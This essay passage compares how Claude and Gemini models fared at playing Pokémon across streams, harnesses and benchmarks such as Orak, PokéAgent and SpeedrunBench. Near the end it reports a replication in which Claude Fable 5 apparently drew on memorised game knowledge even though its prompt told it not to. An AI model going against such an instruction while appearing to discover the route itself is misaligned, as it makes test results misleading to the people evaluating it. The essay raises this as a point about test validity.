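Bradshaw's anonymous friend ran an early test of this kind in April 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 playing Pokémon Red in an extended version of Hershey's basic harness. The friend wrote up the results in *Research Notes*, which Bradshaw edited. All three models had poor vision. In the starting bedroom they usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the stairs, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones by chance. Gemini's vision was slightly better than Claude's, and it identified exit mats and the Pokémon Center more reliably. Claude was better than the other two at recognising when its own earlier statements were nonsense. o3 played some of the best stretches but also spent about 800 actions mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center.

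The friend would not rank Claude above Gemini, because of Claude's poor vision, but was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better either. This is a weak result, since the notes contain no count of milestones and the friend kept changing the harness. The models also got through little of the game. In about 2,000 steps, which cost $30, a model typically got its first Pokémon and reached the next city, and the friend still hoped to see how the models would handle Mt. Moon.

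The friend also found that using an identical harness can favor some models over others, because they handle input formats differently. Hershey's code sent the description of the game as about seven separate pieces of text attached to the result of the last tool call, which worked well for Claude. Gemini needed one long block of text before the screenshot, or it didn't consistently register the picture. o3 often overlooked tool results, so the friend sent it the text and screenshot in a separate message.

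Prompts can favour one model in the same way. Claude explored Viridian Forest, an early maze, much better once it was prompted to do a "depth-first search" (following one path to its end before backing up to try the next). The friend doesn't report whether the phrase helped Gemini as much.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, tested the two models Bradshaw was comparing. Its Pokémon Red test runs up to Brock, the first gym leader, and the score is the share of 12 story events the model triggers. Every model followed the same routine of reviewing its last move, planning the next subtask and choosing an action. Each model received its location, team, inventory and the words on the screen as text, with no pictures. The researchers had picked the routine that worked best for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so they hadn't tuned it to either Gemini or Claude. Gemini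 2.5 Pro averaged 83.3 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and three human novices 86.1.

Gemini reached 10 of the 12 story events in every run. Claude's average and spread fit three runs of 9, 9 and 5 events, so a single bad run accounts for most of the gap. When the researchers added screenshots to the text, Gemini stayed at 10 and Claude's average rose to 72.2 per cent of events, which fits runs of 9, 9 and 8. Gemini's lead shrank to a little over one event.

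This test is the best evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better player. Better vision can't explain its lead, because it led without any pictures. But the test ends at the first badge, which both streams had long passed by April 2025, so it provides little evidence about the problems that stopped Claude later, such as errors that had entered its notes days earlier. The test also had very few runs.

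Orak also gives a rough idea of how much the choice of model can matter. GPT-4o scored 33.3 per cent on Pokémon when it only chose actions and 38.9 when it also reviewed and planned. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini in the full routine added 44 points. The comparison is lopsided, though, because Park and colleagues changed only the reasoning steps and not the model's information and tools, which is where the two streams differed most in April 2025.

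### Newer models on Pokémon Emerald

The PokéAgent Challenge began in July 2025 as a competition for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and Karten and colleagues published their account of it in March 2026. One of its two tracks tests models on Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, and ends at the first gym, after 15 milestones. The organisers describe every harness by the information the model receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its own play, and any extra training for the task. They found that models without a harness completed almost none of the route. General coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI also struggled and often misjudged their progress through the game, even though they used the same models that succeeded in the organisers' own harness.

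The five headings are useful, but the organisers misapplied one of them. The Claude and Gemini streams both already had a critic in April, yet the organisers describe the mid-2025 streams as having no explicit way for the model to evaluate its own decisions.

Five models then played in the organisers' harness. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models' runs. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

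Part of this gap comes from how fast the models think. In this test the game keeps running while the model reasons, whereas both streams paused it, so a slow model loses time on every move. One Claude run took more than three times as long as another, which slow thinking alone would not explain, so Claude must also have played some runs much worse than others. Sonnet 4.5 was also not Anthropic's best player by then, since Opus 4.5 had got past obstacles on the Red stream that had stopped Sonnet 4.5.

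Google had a stake in the result. Google DeepMind, which employs one of the authors, helped fund the challenge, and Google Cloud supplied computing, including credits that entrants could spend on Gemini. But the organisers have released the harness, so others can repeat the comparison.

The competition entries show how much a harness can still help. A Korean team called Deepest finished the same route in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash's average in the organisers' harness. The team's harness had a pathfinder, a guidebook with advice for each milestone, and pictures of the buildings the model needed to find. The result comes from a single run, and a guidebook is more help than either Hershey or Zhang was willing to give.

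*SpeedrunBench* (2026), a more recent test that doesn't include Gemini, measures how many frames of Pokémon Blue a model uses to win the first badge. Anthropic's Opus 5 needed 160,021, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and xAI's Grok 4.6 477,140, against a human record of about 40,435. All three models won the badge, so they would tie on a test that only measured whether they won it. As models improve, speed becomes a more useful measure than how far they get.

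### How both streams reached the end

Gemini's first run ended after 813 hours and about 106,500 actions. According to Google, the second began on 22 May 2025 and took 406.5 hours. It used 36,801 actions. The time halved and the number of actions fell by almost two thirds, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Zhang had finished the harness before the second run started, so Bradshaw's objection to changes during the run no longer applied. But Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model or the harness.

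Gemini still made many mistakes in its second run. It needed seven attempts at the Elite Four, partly because its Pokémon were at lower levels than in the first run. After some of its defeats, it spent hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back. It also treated the item Full Heal as if it restored health, but Full Heal only cures conditions such as poison. Gemini answered correctly when asked directly what the item did.

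After people criticised his elaborate harness, Zhang had Gemini play with less and less help. By about March 2026, Gemini had beaten Blue without the text map, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder strategist, or the labels showing which tiles it could walk on. It could still write its own programs to find routes. Bradshaw's friend considered this harness comparable to Claude's. If so, Gemini won under roughly the same conditions as Claude about two months earlier, though presumably the model was much newer than the one that played in April 2025.

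Claude took a year longer to win. After more than 200,000 actions, Hershey abandoned the run Bradshaw had written about, with Claude still at three badges. Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further than the Rocket Hideout and the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. Opus 4.5 got past both in late 2025 and went on to win all eight badges, but slowly. It spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because the key it needed was lying on the floor and it treated items on the floor as worthless. After 230,000 steps it was stuck in the Victory Road cave. Opus 4.6 reached that cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months.

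Most of this history comes from two later LessWrong posts, from December 2025 and May 2026. A friend of Bradshaw's, apparently the same one each time, wrote most of each post, and Bradshaw edited them. Bradshaw wrote the April 2025 post comparing Gemini and Claude.

The friend believed that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the floor switches in Victory Road's boulder puzzles. A viewer disagreed, at least about 4.6, saying it had sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile and dismissed it as decoration. The viewer's account is more specific, and if it's right, the failure was partly one of reasoning, because a player who needs somewhere to put a boulder ought to try the one tile that looks different.

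Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had changed the harness again by then, and the model could zoom in on part of the screen, save screenshots for later and send longer sequences of button presses in a single turn. Over the preceding versions, he had also removed the critic, some visual hints and general advice on how to play. Longer sequences make step counts hard to compare, and one viewer thought that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than 4.6 to get equally far. Opus 4.7 was also lucky never to have a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that lets the player leave a cave at once. Earlier Claudes had often used it in desperation and lost their progress.

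The friend thought the new tools had not determined the outcome, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. That is plausible, but nobody has run an older Claude in the new harness to check.

### Playing from memory

The following month, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no map, navigation tool or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. This result is close to what Bradshaw had asked for, a model that manages Pokémon mostly on its own. Anthropic did not give the step count, cost or number of attempts.

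In July, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) repeated the first part of the game with a home-made harness that gave Fable 5 only the current screenshot, its own notes, summaries of earlier play and a tool for pressing buttons. Playing a Chinese fan translation, the model won the first badge in 1,785 turns at a cost of $65.40.

Hu then read Fable 5's reasoning and found that it referred to events the game had not yet reached. On turn 78 the model wrote down a plan to collect Oak's Parcel, which the game did not give it until turn 219. The prompt had told it not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon. Fable 5 evidently still needed vision to find doors, read menus and steer around obstacles, but it didn't have to discover where to go.

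Hu tried the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, which takes place in a different region. Fable 5 knew the name of the town it had to reach, but it failed to cross the first long road in 763 turns, including three starts from the beginning. Hu concluded that the model plays as well as it remembers the map. One obstacle in one game is weak evidence for that, and the money ran out before the model could try further. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have both finished Crystal with better tools. GPT-5.1 took 9,454 steps and had a map that filled in as it explored. A harness that draws the map may make up for gaps in a model's memory of it.

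Memorised knowledge makes Pokémon a worse test of how a model would handle an unfamiliar game. This knowledge affects a comparison between two models only if one remembers more or uses what it remembers better. Hu proposed testing models on an altered version of the game, where the map they remember would be wrong.

### Why Gemini was ahead in April 2025

Zhang attributed Gemini's lead to his better harness. In April the friend suggested that Gemini might have been able to see a tree that Claude could not. By May 2026 the friend explained the same stretch of the game differently, saying Gemini had memorised that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side. Later Claudes knew this too.

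A single tree could explain much of the gap on 19 April, because Claude had spent weeks without getting past it. But knowing about a tree doesn't guarantee finding it. Opus 4.5 knew it needed to cut something to get into Erika's gym, yet it circled the building for about 8,000 steps and tried to cut through the roof. It found the tree only when it came back more than 13,000 steps later. If Gemini's map already carried the "cuttable" label in April, Gemini would have known where to look from memory and which tile to cut from the harness.

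The tree can't explain why later Claudes were stuck for months in the Rocket Hideout, which lies beyond it. Gemini had been stuck there too, until Zhang gave it the pathfinder. Even Opus 4.5 had some help, because Hershey had changed the harness to mark spinner tiles as obstacles and to wait until the character stopped spinning before taking the screenshot. From that point in the game on, Zhang's explanation is the most convincing of the three.

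None of these three factors explains Gemini's lead in Orak, where both models had the same harness, neither had to recognise trees on a screen, and the test ended well before Cerulean City. So Gemini may also have been somewhat better at deciding what to do next.
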